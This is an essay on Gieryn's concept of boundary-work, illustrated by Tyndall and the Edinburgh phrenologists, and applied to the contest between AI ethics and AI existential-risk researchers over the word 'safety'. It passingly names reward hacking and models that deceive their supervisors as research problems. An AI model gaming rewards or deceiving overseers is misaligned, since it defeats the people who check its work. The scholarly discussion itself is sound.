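# Boundary-work: Gieryn's account of how science is demarcated, and the disputes over what counts as AI safety

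## How boundary-work operates in Gieryn's account

Boundary-work is a term from the sociology of science for how scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from a rival activity and so win authority, money or independence for themselves. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced it with three case studies in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), and he was still developing the idea twenty-five years later. Other scholars have since used it to study climate research, health regulation and business. People who argue about what counts as AI safety research do a good deal of boundary-work, though they rarely use the term.

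The idea of boundary-work grew out of an older philosophical question, known as the demarcation problem, about what, if anything, distinguishes science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A theory that can accommodate any result is therefore not science, however many confirmations its followers collect. The sociologist Robert Merton looked at scientists' conduct instead of logic and traced the reliability of science partly to four norms: scientists share their findings (Merton called this communism), judge claims without regard to who makes them, put the search for truth ahead of private gain, and subject every claim to organized skepticism.

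Neither answer held up well. Popper's criterion counts false claims as scientific if they are testable. Astrologers make such claims, which have failed when researchers tested them. Merton's norms describe many people who are not scientists, and many scientists don't follow them. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan reviewed the history of such attempts and called demarcation a pseudo-problem. He argued that we should ask whether a belief is well founded, and that the label "scientific" adds nothing to the answer. Some philosophers disagreed and still propose criteria, often several together instead of a single test.

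Gieryn, writing in the same year, noticed that while scholars failed to find the line between science and non-science, other people drew it routinely in their work. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy. The National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, funds some physicists but no psychics. Journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Careers and budgets depend on these decisions. So Gieryn set aside the question of what science is and asked how people draw the line in practice and what they gain by drawing it in one place rather than another.

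Gieryn defined boundary-work as the "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build a social boundary that marks some intellectual activity as non-science. For him, the institution includes scientists and their methods, knowledge, values and organization of work. A speaker can draw the line at any of these, for example by claiming that rivals never experiment or that they are in it for the money. The selected characteristics may be true of science, or true enough, but the speaker picks them because they make a particular rival look like an outsider. Gieryn calls that rival the contrast case and compares it to a foil in fiction, such as Watson, who helps readers know Sherlock Holmes better.

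### John Tyndall's two boundaries

Gieryn's fullest example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, where his duties included public lectures on the progress of science. Science then paid poorly in Britain. Tyndall's friend Thomas Henry Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of skill in biology was sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese". Tyndall wanted public money for research and a place for science in education, but two groups stood in the way.

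One was the clergy. In a national crisis, the government would ask a high Anglican official to call a day of prayer, as it did over cattle plague in 1865, cholera in 1866 and the Prince of Wales's typhoid in 1871. The prince recovered, and clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would direct the nation's prayers at one hospital and compare its death rate before and after. Nobody ran it, but the proposal set off a furious public row. Churchmen also had power over what students learned. In Tyndall's native Ireland, the Catholic Church turned down laymen's request to add the physical sciences to the Catholic university's curriculum.

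Tyndall distinguished science from religion by describing science as empirical. Scientists check their theories against observed facts, he said, while theologians resent any attempt to verify theirs. He also called science useful because it improves the nation's material condition, and he left poetry and emotion to religion. In his view, the book of Genesis was beautiful as a poem but harmful as a treatise on nature.

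The engineers and craftsmen, whom Gieryn groups under the Victorian word "mechanics", posed a different problem for Tyndall. They had built steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done it without help from scientists. The writer Samuel Smiles observed in 1874 that the great achievements of English engineering belonged mostly to self-educated men of humble station. If that was so, the Treasury had little reason to pay for laboratories. Tyndall could not distinguish scientists from mechanics by calling science "empirical and useful", because mechanics also did useful work and dealt constantly with facts.

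To distinguish science from mechanics, Tyndall called it theoretical. In an 1876 lecture in Glasgow on brewing beer, he granted that brewers had learned from long experience how to succeed, but said they didn't know why their methods worked and couldn't explain why a batch turned sour. He blamed their reliance on "empirical observation", which is close to what he praised in science when arguing against theologians. He also called science pure, because the discoverer wants knowledge while the mechanic wants money. He pointed out that nobody asks for the practical value of Homer's *Iliad*, and argued that science is also a means of culture.

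The appeal to purity helped him answer an argument against government funding of research. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for research themselves because they would recover the cost through their profits. That argument did not apply to science valued as culture, since no manufacturer would pay for culture. Gieryn adds a suggestion from the historian Everett Mendelsohn that Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were more likely to make room for a discipline of the mind than for a way of making money.

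| Contrast case | Obstacle it posed | Science, as Tyndall described it | The rival, as Tyndall described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Clergy had authority over explanations of nature and could keep science out of the curriculum | Empirical, useful, skeptical, objective | Metaphysical, consoling, dogmatic, emotional |
| Mechanics | Engineers' success suggested that technical progress needed no publicly funded research | Theoretical, pure, systematic, valuable as culture | Reliant on trial and error, ignorant of causes, out for profit |

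This case is strongest as evidence because the same man, with the same ambitions, describes science differently when he faces a different rival. Gieryn's own page references complicate the picture, though. The passage on "useful knowledge" that he cites for the boundary with religion and the passage on the *Iliad* that he cites for the boundary with mechanics are on consecutive pages of the same 1905 edition of Tyndall's writings. Tyndall apparently made both claims to one audience, one soon after the other. That fits a man who held both views and emphasized whichever he needed better than it fits a speaker who changed his description to suit his opponent. The two views also don't strictly conflict, since someone can believe that research brings practical benefits in the long run and that the prospect of those benefits is a poor way to judge it.

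It is harder to say whether the lectures worked. Gieryn writes that Tyndall's ideology "seems to have improved the fortunes of science", and reports that by 1914 public money for civil scientific research had reached 2 million pounds, an unprecedented 3.6 percent of all civil expenditure. He is right to be cautious, because Tyndall had been dead for twenty-one years by then, and Gieryn does not weigh Tyndall's rhetoric against other possible causes of the increase, such as industrial and military competition with Germany. Tyndall lost one contest that had a clear outcome. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866 and pressed for more fundamental research, but the Board preferred the advice of its engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

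### Strains, interests and good faith

To explain why Tyndall had such different descriptions available, Gieryn combines two theories of ideology that sociologists had often treated as competitors. Talcott Parsons and his followers held that people produce ideologies to cope with strain, the conflicting demands of a social role. Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim saw ideologies as weapons that groups use to pursue their interests. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had already suggested that one ideology could do both, and Gieryn gave strains and interests separate roles in his explanation.

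In Gieryn's account, scientists draw their descriptions of science from strains, or tensions, within it. They are expected to be original, which means making a discovery first, and humble, which means not fighting over who made it first. Their knowledge is both theoretical and empirical, and although anyone may check it in principle, only experts can in practice. Each side of such a pair gives a speaker a repertoire, or ready set of descriptions. Gieryn developed this idea from the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who had proposed reading Merton's four norms as a vocabulary that scientists use to describe themselves to outsiders, rather than as rules that constrain them. Guided by their interests, speakers choose the repertoire that best separates science from the obstacle they currently face.

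Gieryn concludes that nobody can accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied. He argues that anyone who treats such descriptions as illusions invented for gain must assume an unrealistically gullible public and a thoroughly cynical profession. This argument is a little hasty, because people can mislead by choosing which truths to tell, and a published lecture is weak evidence of what the lecturer privately thought. It does establish that boundary-work doesn't require lying, so showing that someone has done it doesn't prove they said anything false.

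A recent survey offers evidence for the claim about strains. In *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, Dubova and Liu (2026) asked 92 scientists and 99 members of the public how much they agreed with common pictures of science, including a search for truth, a mirror of nature and a free marketplace of ideas. The scientists disagreed with one another more than the public did. One professor of management objected to comparing science to touching reality, saying that science is mostly thinking and not doing, which is roughly what Tyndall told the mechanics. Members of the public tended to idealize science as a reliable machine for finding objective truths. So scientists do describe science in several ways, as Gieryn supposed. But disagreement among scientists does not show that each of them is ambivalent, and the survey provides no evidence on whether they choose their descriptions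 for advantage.

That half of the theory is harder to test. Gieryn infers a speaker's interest from how well the description serves the speaker's goal. Tyndall's words were well suited to winning support, so the wish for support apparently guided his choice of them. Almost any flattering account of a profession would pass this test. Gieryn did not try the stricter tests of looking for speakers who keep a description when it works against their interests, or for descriptions that change when only the speaker's interests change.

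### Three occasions, and a line inside science

The 1983 paper ends with three occasions on which Gieryn expects people to resort to boundary-work:

- **Expansion.** Members of a profession want authority over a domain that others already claim, and they sharpen the contrast with those others to their own advantage. Tyndall did this twice over.
- **Monopolization.** They want to keep authority and resources to themselves, and they shut out competitors with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Gieryn's case is the Edinburgh anatomists' campaign against the phrenologists, who read character from the bumps on a skull.
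- **Protection of autonomy.** They want to keep outsiders from controlling their work, and they place the blame for its consequences on people outside the profession, as a National Academy of Sciences panel did in 1982 when officials worried about Soviet use of American research.

Gieryn regards all three goals as ordinary parts of how an occupation becomes a profession, and he mentions physicians, artists and craftsmen as others who talk this way. He adds that the same style is "no doubt useful" for separating disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations within science. Applying his account to AI depends heavily on that remark, because the people in those disputes are very often researchers with similar training, and they are usually arguing over a boundary within the field, not the boundary of science as a whole. But Gieryn makes the point in only two sentences, one of them a quotation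 from a history of biochemistry, and doesn't work through an example.

Gieryn chose his three cases to illustrate the concept, one for each occasion for boundary-work, and they do it well. They show that scientists in settings as different as Edinburgh in the early 1800s and Washington in 1982 have argued this way, but not how often scientists who want money or freedom do something else, such as lobbying quietly or striking a bargain with the rival. A researcher who starts from famous public quarrels will find boundary-work in most of them. Gieryn concedes in a footnote that boundary-work sometimes fails.

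### Cultural maps and the later list of forms

Gieryn returned to the subject at book length in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998, usually cited as 1999). The book is about why people believe scientists, which is usually explained by objective methods or powerful instruments. Gieryn looks "downstream" instead, to the moment when a scientific claim leaves the laboratory and enters a courtroom, a boardroom or a living room. People there can't repeat the experiment, so they have to decide whom to trust. He argues that they decide using cultural maps, which show where science lies in relation to neighbors such as faith, ideology and nonsense. Rival parties offer them rival maps. Gieryn follows this contest through the case of Tyndall again, cold fusion, organic farming, and debates in the US Congress over whether social science is science, and he finds no stable criterion that settles all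 of them.

Gieryn's 1983 definition concerned scientists addressing the public, but in his 2008 chapter *Cultural Boundaries* he counts would-be scientists, journalists, judges and ordinary people among those who do boundary-work. His example is *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania had to decide whether a public school board could bring intelligent design, the doctrine that life shows the work of a designer, into science classes. Eric Rothschild, for the plaintiffs, described science as a matter of data, laboratory work and testable hypotheses, and said that intelligent design had none of these. Patrick Gillen, for the board, described science as a refusal to rule out explanations merely because the dominant theory excludes them, and he likened intelligent design to early quantum mechanics. Both lawyers spoke of science with respect,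 but each emphasized the features of it that suited his client. Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design is religion.

Gieryn notes that rivals in such disputes often invoke Popper's criterion and reputation, so that a philosopher's answer to the demarcation problem becomes one more repertoire for them to use. Gieryn does not judge which side is right. He holds that the lawyers' descriptions of science "cannot be analyzed in terms of their accuracy", only in terms of their usefulness to each side. This claim is stronger than his method requires. A sociologist can ask why Rothschild emphasized testability, and anyone can still ask whether intelligent design makes a testable prediction, because answering one question does not settle the other.

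Most of the time, nobody is disputing what counts as science. Gieryn contrasts the courthouse with the Clark Center, a laboratory building at Stanford University that opened in 2003, where researchers do their experiments and have no reason to ask whether the work is science. Boundary-work begins when someone contests a claim to credibility. *Beyond regulatory compression*, an article on the regulation of health research, quotes a passage in which Gieryn says that people "episodically" establish, enlarge, police and sometimes erase the boundaries of science, as the need arises.

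Gieryn's later list of forms keeps expansion and protection of autonomy but replaces the 1983 paper's monopolization with expulsion. Either word would cover the dispute between the anatomists and the phrenologists. Monopolization describes one group's aim of keeping the authority and resources of science for itself, whereas expulsion describes the act of denying that a rival who claims to be scientific really is. To call a dispute monopolization, an observer has to judge motives and assume that one side already holds most of the authority and resources. Expulsion is visible in what people say. Both sides can do it at once, each calling the other pseudoscientific, and it can happen where there is little money or prestige to monopolize.

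Expulsion also differs from what Tyndall did to the clergy. Tyndall wanted the authority that bishops held. None of them claimed to be a physicist, and he did not accuse any of them of being a bad one. Where both parties do claim to be scientists, the standing of science itself is rarely at risk, whoever wins. Erikainen and Stewart (2020) apply Gieryn's book to news coverage of home-made responses to the coronavirus in *Credibility Contests*. They describe boundary-work as the separation of "real science" from "posers", and they observe that the contestants usually appeal to science even when they disagree about what it is.

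### Terms for the AI disputes

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether it covers all such harm or mainly catastrophes. AI ethics is research on harms, mostly from systems already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody has to answer for. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The definitions overlap, and some researchers work under more than one.

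## Expansion: AI ethics, existential risk and the claim to the word "safety"

Philanthropists used to fund most AI safety research. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, governments overtook them around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and funding bodies entered the field, and investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. With this much money involved, it matters which research counts as "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries also influence what its researchers have to read, who works with whom, and which experts officials listen to.

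Gieryn's cases don't include AI, but expansion, his term for claiming a domain that others also claim, looks like a promising description of the dispute over the word "safety". Researchers in AI ethics and in existential risk both want the word, which engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants were using before either group.

### How two communities came to want the same word

Research on existential risk began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI system far more capable than people could escape their control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned such worries into tasks for machine-learning researchers. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

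In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how a community grew up around this work. They describe people who share moral convictions as well as methods, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The community recruited through web forums and career advice, and it produced knowledge through forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Its members then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations. In 2022 it received a large amount of money from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The community continued after FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

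Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths too.

AI ethics had a more academic start. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) trace it to studies of systems already in use, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 work on unequal error rates in face analysis, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018.

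The communities share some problems, including how to understand opaque models and how people can supervise them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out their standing complaints about each other. Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system.

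### What should the word cover?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers algorithmic bias and surveillance as well as terrorism and runaway machines. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if they saw it, and they quote similar official descriptions of the field. In practice, though, researchers often treat bias and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore call the broad definition the manifest concept, meaning the one people believe they are using. The operative concept is the one that governs how people actually apply the word.

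Their argument is openly about which concept it would be best to have. They point out that the work on either side of the usual line is continuous. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model turns inputs into outputs, could help expose both a model that deceives its supervisors and one that discriminates in a way its outputs don't reveal. They also want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. I think that is right, but someone who believes extinction outweighs every other harm can accept the Safety Conception, judge each project on its merits, and still send all the money to work on preventing extinction. Accepting that conception would, however, make it hard to keep ethics researchers out of policy discussions on the ground that their subject isn't safety.

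The narrower definition limits AI safety to preventing catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, opposes it but reports two possible arguments for it, that fixes for today's systems may not work on a superintelligent one and that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding on critical problems. Kasirzadeh answers that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. But regulators could learn from plane crashes because humanity survived them, so the history of aviation doesn't answer the worry about a failure with no survivors. Kasirzadeh has a better reply to the second argument, that a preoccupation with extinction can crowd out useful research and make lawmakers think of science fiction, whereas visible benefits now could sustain support for work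 on distant risks.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, ask how far the meaning of "safety" has already shifted, without defending either definition. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, as they did with "bullying" once it happened online, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases.

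Fearnley and Habli compare newer uses of "safety" with its meaning in safety science, the engineering discipline, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, extending the word to systemic injustice or existential risk is horizontal creep, and extending it to chatbots' effects on their users' moods is vertical creep.

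This is awkward for anyone in either community who regards the other as the newcomer, but the conclusion depends on where Fearnley and Habli started. If they had started from the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, only injustice would look like an addition. Their case is also weaker for existential risk than for injustice, because death is a core concern of safety science and extinction is the death of everyone. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the capacity to create value, which engineers did not traditionally assess.

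They don't say whether the creep is good or bad overall. It might push developers to specify which harms they have dealt with, but a word that covers everything doesn't help anyone make decisions. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, made that complaint about the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, saying it stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination at work.

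### How the definition changes the count

Anyone who measures AI safety research must first choose a definition, and that choice can determine much of the result, as three projects show.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two research databases for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, then excluded any paper that did not give a need for safe AI as a motivation or that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 of the 2,783 candidates.

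The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Analysts labeled articles by hand, and ETO used their labels to build a classifier that could sort the rest.

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They chose a narrow definition of safety, centered on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action.

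Four imaginary papers show where the rules differ:

| Paper | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025 review) | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that tolerates mislabeled data | Safety, if it matches the search and cites a need for safe AI | Safety | Reliability |
| A test for racial bias in a language model | Safety, on the same conditions | Safety | Ethics, unless it is mainly about the safety of the most capable models |
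| A philosophical argument about what fairness requires | Safety, on the same conditions | Usually not safety | Ethics |
| A method for controlling a deceptive model | Safety, on the same conditions | Safety | Safety |

ETO also usually leaves out research agendas, so it might not count *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as AI safety research. ETO tells readers to treat its figures as estimates.

The results of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review depend largely on its rules for finding and selecting papers. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers (corrupted or unusual data), while existential risk came up in some papers in the smallest of the eight groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that the field is much broader than its public image. But "robust" is an ordinary word in statistics, and a search for it will find a lot of work on noisy data. They also left out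 web forum discussions and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, which is where much of the existential-risk community does its work, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro found, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that their finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction", because their rules put most work on social bias in the ethics category. To get around this, they offer three measures they describe as independent of the label. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, isn't independent, because the rules have already moved most papers on racial bias elsewhere. Another is where race-focused papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent of all the papers.

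The third is the most persuasive. The models recorded which vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, whatever the paper's category, and only 3 of 254 race-focused papers used the language of safety. The 254 include papers on harm done by safety measures themselves, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers who study racial harm therefore seldom claim the word "safety" for it, which counts against describing AI ethics as a field expanding into safety.

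Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both pairs had classified. The labels matched fairly well for ethics but poorly for safety. Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81 percent of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, but to only 27 percent of those classified as safety. They put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. The totals differ accordingly, although the two pairs did not cover exactly the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller have about as many purely safety papers (2,874) as purely ethics papers (2,959), while Silva and Oduro have almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

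Catastrophe is rare as an explicit topic in both sets of papers, and the choice of definition doesn't seem to explain this. Even with their narrow definition, Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3 percent of the safety total, on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Catastrophe may still motivate much of the work on interpretability and training, since an abstract need not mention a paper's motive.

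### How little the two fields engage

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences to 6,442, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in that set. Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent joined people in the same category, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5 percent of papers accounted for over 85 percent of the connections between the fields.

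The pattern is real, but it is less dramatic than it sounds. People mostly write papers with colleagues and students who work on similar things, and a comparison with random labels can't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than any other two specialties. Also, 51 percent of authors in the network had keywords from both fields. One stray keyword is enough to put an author in this group, so the figure doesn't prove that they work in both, but it does suggest that the fields aren't completely separate.

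Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say about the other field. They collected 3,555 papers, with the ethics half from FAccT and AIES and the safety half from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

- **Radical confrontation** is an active effort to discredit the other side.
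- **Disengagement** is a refusal to engage with the substance of the disagreement.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** means that the fields share a venue or a document but pursue separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging** means that researchers state their disagreements and look for problems they can work on together.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used those scores to assign each paper a mode. They classified 95.4 percent of papers as disengagement and the remaining 163 as coexistence (72), bridging (59) or confrontation (32). The confrontation papers were 26 ethics papers (1.48 percent of all ethics papers) and 6 safety papers (0.34 percent of all safety papers).

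"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of that 95.4 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, which the scores can't detect. A paper on noisy data that never mentions ethics gets the same label as one whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. So does a paper that mentions the other field in passing. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

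The small numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the check wasn't fully independent. Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group, which has more than 3,300. If the model had misclassified 1% of that group, those papers would outnumber the confrontation category.

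I hesitate to conclude from the 26 and the 6 that ethics researchers are more aggressive. FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, while the conferences where most safety papers appear mainly accept experimental papers. Almost 94 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's set rely on automated metrics. Safety researchers who wanted to attack AI ethics would probably do so on forums or social media, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection doesn't cover.

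### Arguments in front of the public

Research papers contain few confrontations. We would expect this if boundary-work belongs mainly to public argument, as Gieryn's 1983 definition implies, but we would also expect it if the quarrel were minor. Statements to journalists and governments are a better test.

Silva and Oduro quote two examples from 2023. An interviewer for the news program *Democracy Now!* asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, these issues "cease to even matter". *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about risks that Gebru had raised in a paper on language models. Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

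Both men ranked the harms, but neither said that research on bias isn't science, or even that it isn't safety. Although a listener who accepts the ranking may well give AI ethics less attention, which is one aim of boundary-work, strictly speaking neither man put anyone outside a boundary.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, came closer to expansion at the British summit that November. She asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were "not existential" for the woman they threaten. She was claiming "existential", the other side's strongest word, for a harm that AI ethics studies. Because she was a politician, this is boundary-work only in Gieryn's later, wider sense.

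Kasirzadeh, who presented the same review to two audiences, is a closer parallel to Tyndall. The journal article with Gyevnár says that the review omits most preprints and forum posts, and asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The version for a policy website reports, without that warning, that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt with extinction. It also contrasts engineers who fix "today's brittle systems" with firms that draft speculative pledges about preventing doomsday. The public version has a sharper contrast and fewer qualifications, as Gieryn would expect, but the difference is one of degree. Short opinion pieces lose caveats, the journal article already argued for a broad definition, and both versions call existential risk a legitimate subject.

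Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "boundary work" in their 2026 paper for the way each community polices who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics. They apply it to confrontation in general, including in research papers, which seems right to me. Most of the boundary-work may happen in public argument, but the research paper *Whose Safety?* contests the boundary of safety on nearly every page.

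### Safety as a shared word

On another reading, the vagueness of "safety" is useful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls "safety" a boundary object, something definite enough for several groups to recognize but loose enough for each to use in its own way, so they can cooperate without agreeing on what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional zoologists used the same specimens for different purposes.

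Wang's best example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. It dealt with civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and monitoring foreign actors who train models, all under the heading of safe AI. People who worried about any one of these could support the order without accepting the others' idea of safety. The declaration that annoyed Tasioulas worked in much the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's coexistence papers may be a small academic example, since they place the two fields' concerns side by side without working out how they fit.

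This describes such documents better than expansion does, because nobody had to give up a claim for somebody else to make one. But Wang notes that a shared word can hide a conflict. US controls on chip exports to China count as a safety measure because they may slow the spread of powerful systems, yet the tension they cause with China could add to existential risk.

Expansion is the better description once someone has to choose between meanings of "safety". Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. A legislature that writes one standard into law, or a funder with a single budget for "AI safety", has to decide whose meaning counts, which gives groups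 that were happy to share the word a reason to fight over it.

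## Calling a rival unscientific: phrenology, cold fusion and catastrophic AI risk

People who argue over the word "safety" usually accept one another as researchers. Some critics of work on existential risk go further and say it isn't science. Gieryn would call this move "expulsion", and his main example is a dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh in the early 1800s.

### The Edinburgh phrenologists

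Phrenology began with Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist and physician who held that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within the brain, and that a bigger organ means a stronger faculty. A writer in the *Edinburgh Review* called this "trash" in 1803. But George Combe, the lawyer who became phrenology's chief advocate in Edinburgh, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. He and the anatomists disagreed about his motives, whether anyone could test phrenology, and who was competent to judge it.

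The anatomists accused Combe of serving a religious and political cause. He claimed that phrenology gave Christianity its true philosophical basis, and phrenologists traced piety to the size of an organ of "veneration". He also lobbied for prisons to train inmates for jobs that suited their innate capacities, which a phrenologist would read from their heads. The anatomists said that a man on such a mission could not weigh evidence dispassionately. Combe replied that science can settle religious and political questions too.

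Critics also said that phrenology was too vague to test. Francis Jeffrey asked why the brain had an organ for love of children but none for love of horses, and complained that phrenologists equivocated to escape refutation. But the philosopher William Hamilton did test one of Combe's claims, that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton's experiments indicated the opposite. Combe kept the claim and responded that Hamilton's measurements didn't matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

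Combe and Hamilton also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Combe told his audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves. Hamilton challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt for it and could not be impartial, and he compared himself to Galileo.

Combe got little of what he asked for. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their ideas, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. In 1836 he lost the competition for the university's chair of logic to Hamilton.

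### Cold fusion

Gieryn devotes a chapter of his later book to a modern case, cold fusion. In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Within weeks Utah's legislature voted $5 million for the work. Physicists objected that the two had gone to the press before other scientists could examine the details, and that the reported heat came without the radiation that fusion should produce. Supporters suspected the physicists of protecting their budgets for conventional fusion. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment, and most could not reproduce the result. That November a US Department of Energy panel reported no convincing evidence for the claim.

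### Motives in the AI dispute

Critics of research on catastrophic AI risk raise the same three complaints that the anatomists raised against Combe.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest accusation about motive in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements inspired both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and the fear that it will destroy us. Other critics accuse companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful and keep regulators busy with the future. The comparison to religion has also returned. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer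 that academics used to regard the field as suspiciously as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, makes a similar accusation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds that his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* recasts worries about inequality, ethics and precaution as ideological or irrational, so he dismisses both Gebru's concerns and those of the people she criticizes.

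Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to the charge of industry interest. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this growth, and they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They add that many academics and others without an executive's stake in the industry signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

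This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is a marketing device. It is a weaker answer to Gebru and Torres, who complain more about conviction than about profit. A critic could also ask the same question of Swoboda and colleagues, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. That is a reason to read their argument carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument.

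### Can anyone test the prediction?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the belief that AI will kill everyone unscientific. He asked what its testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

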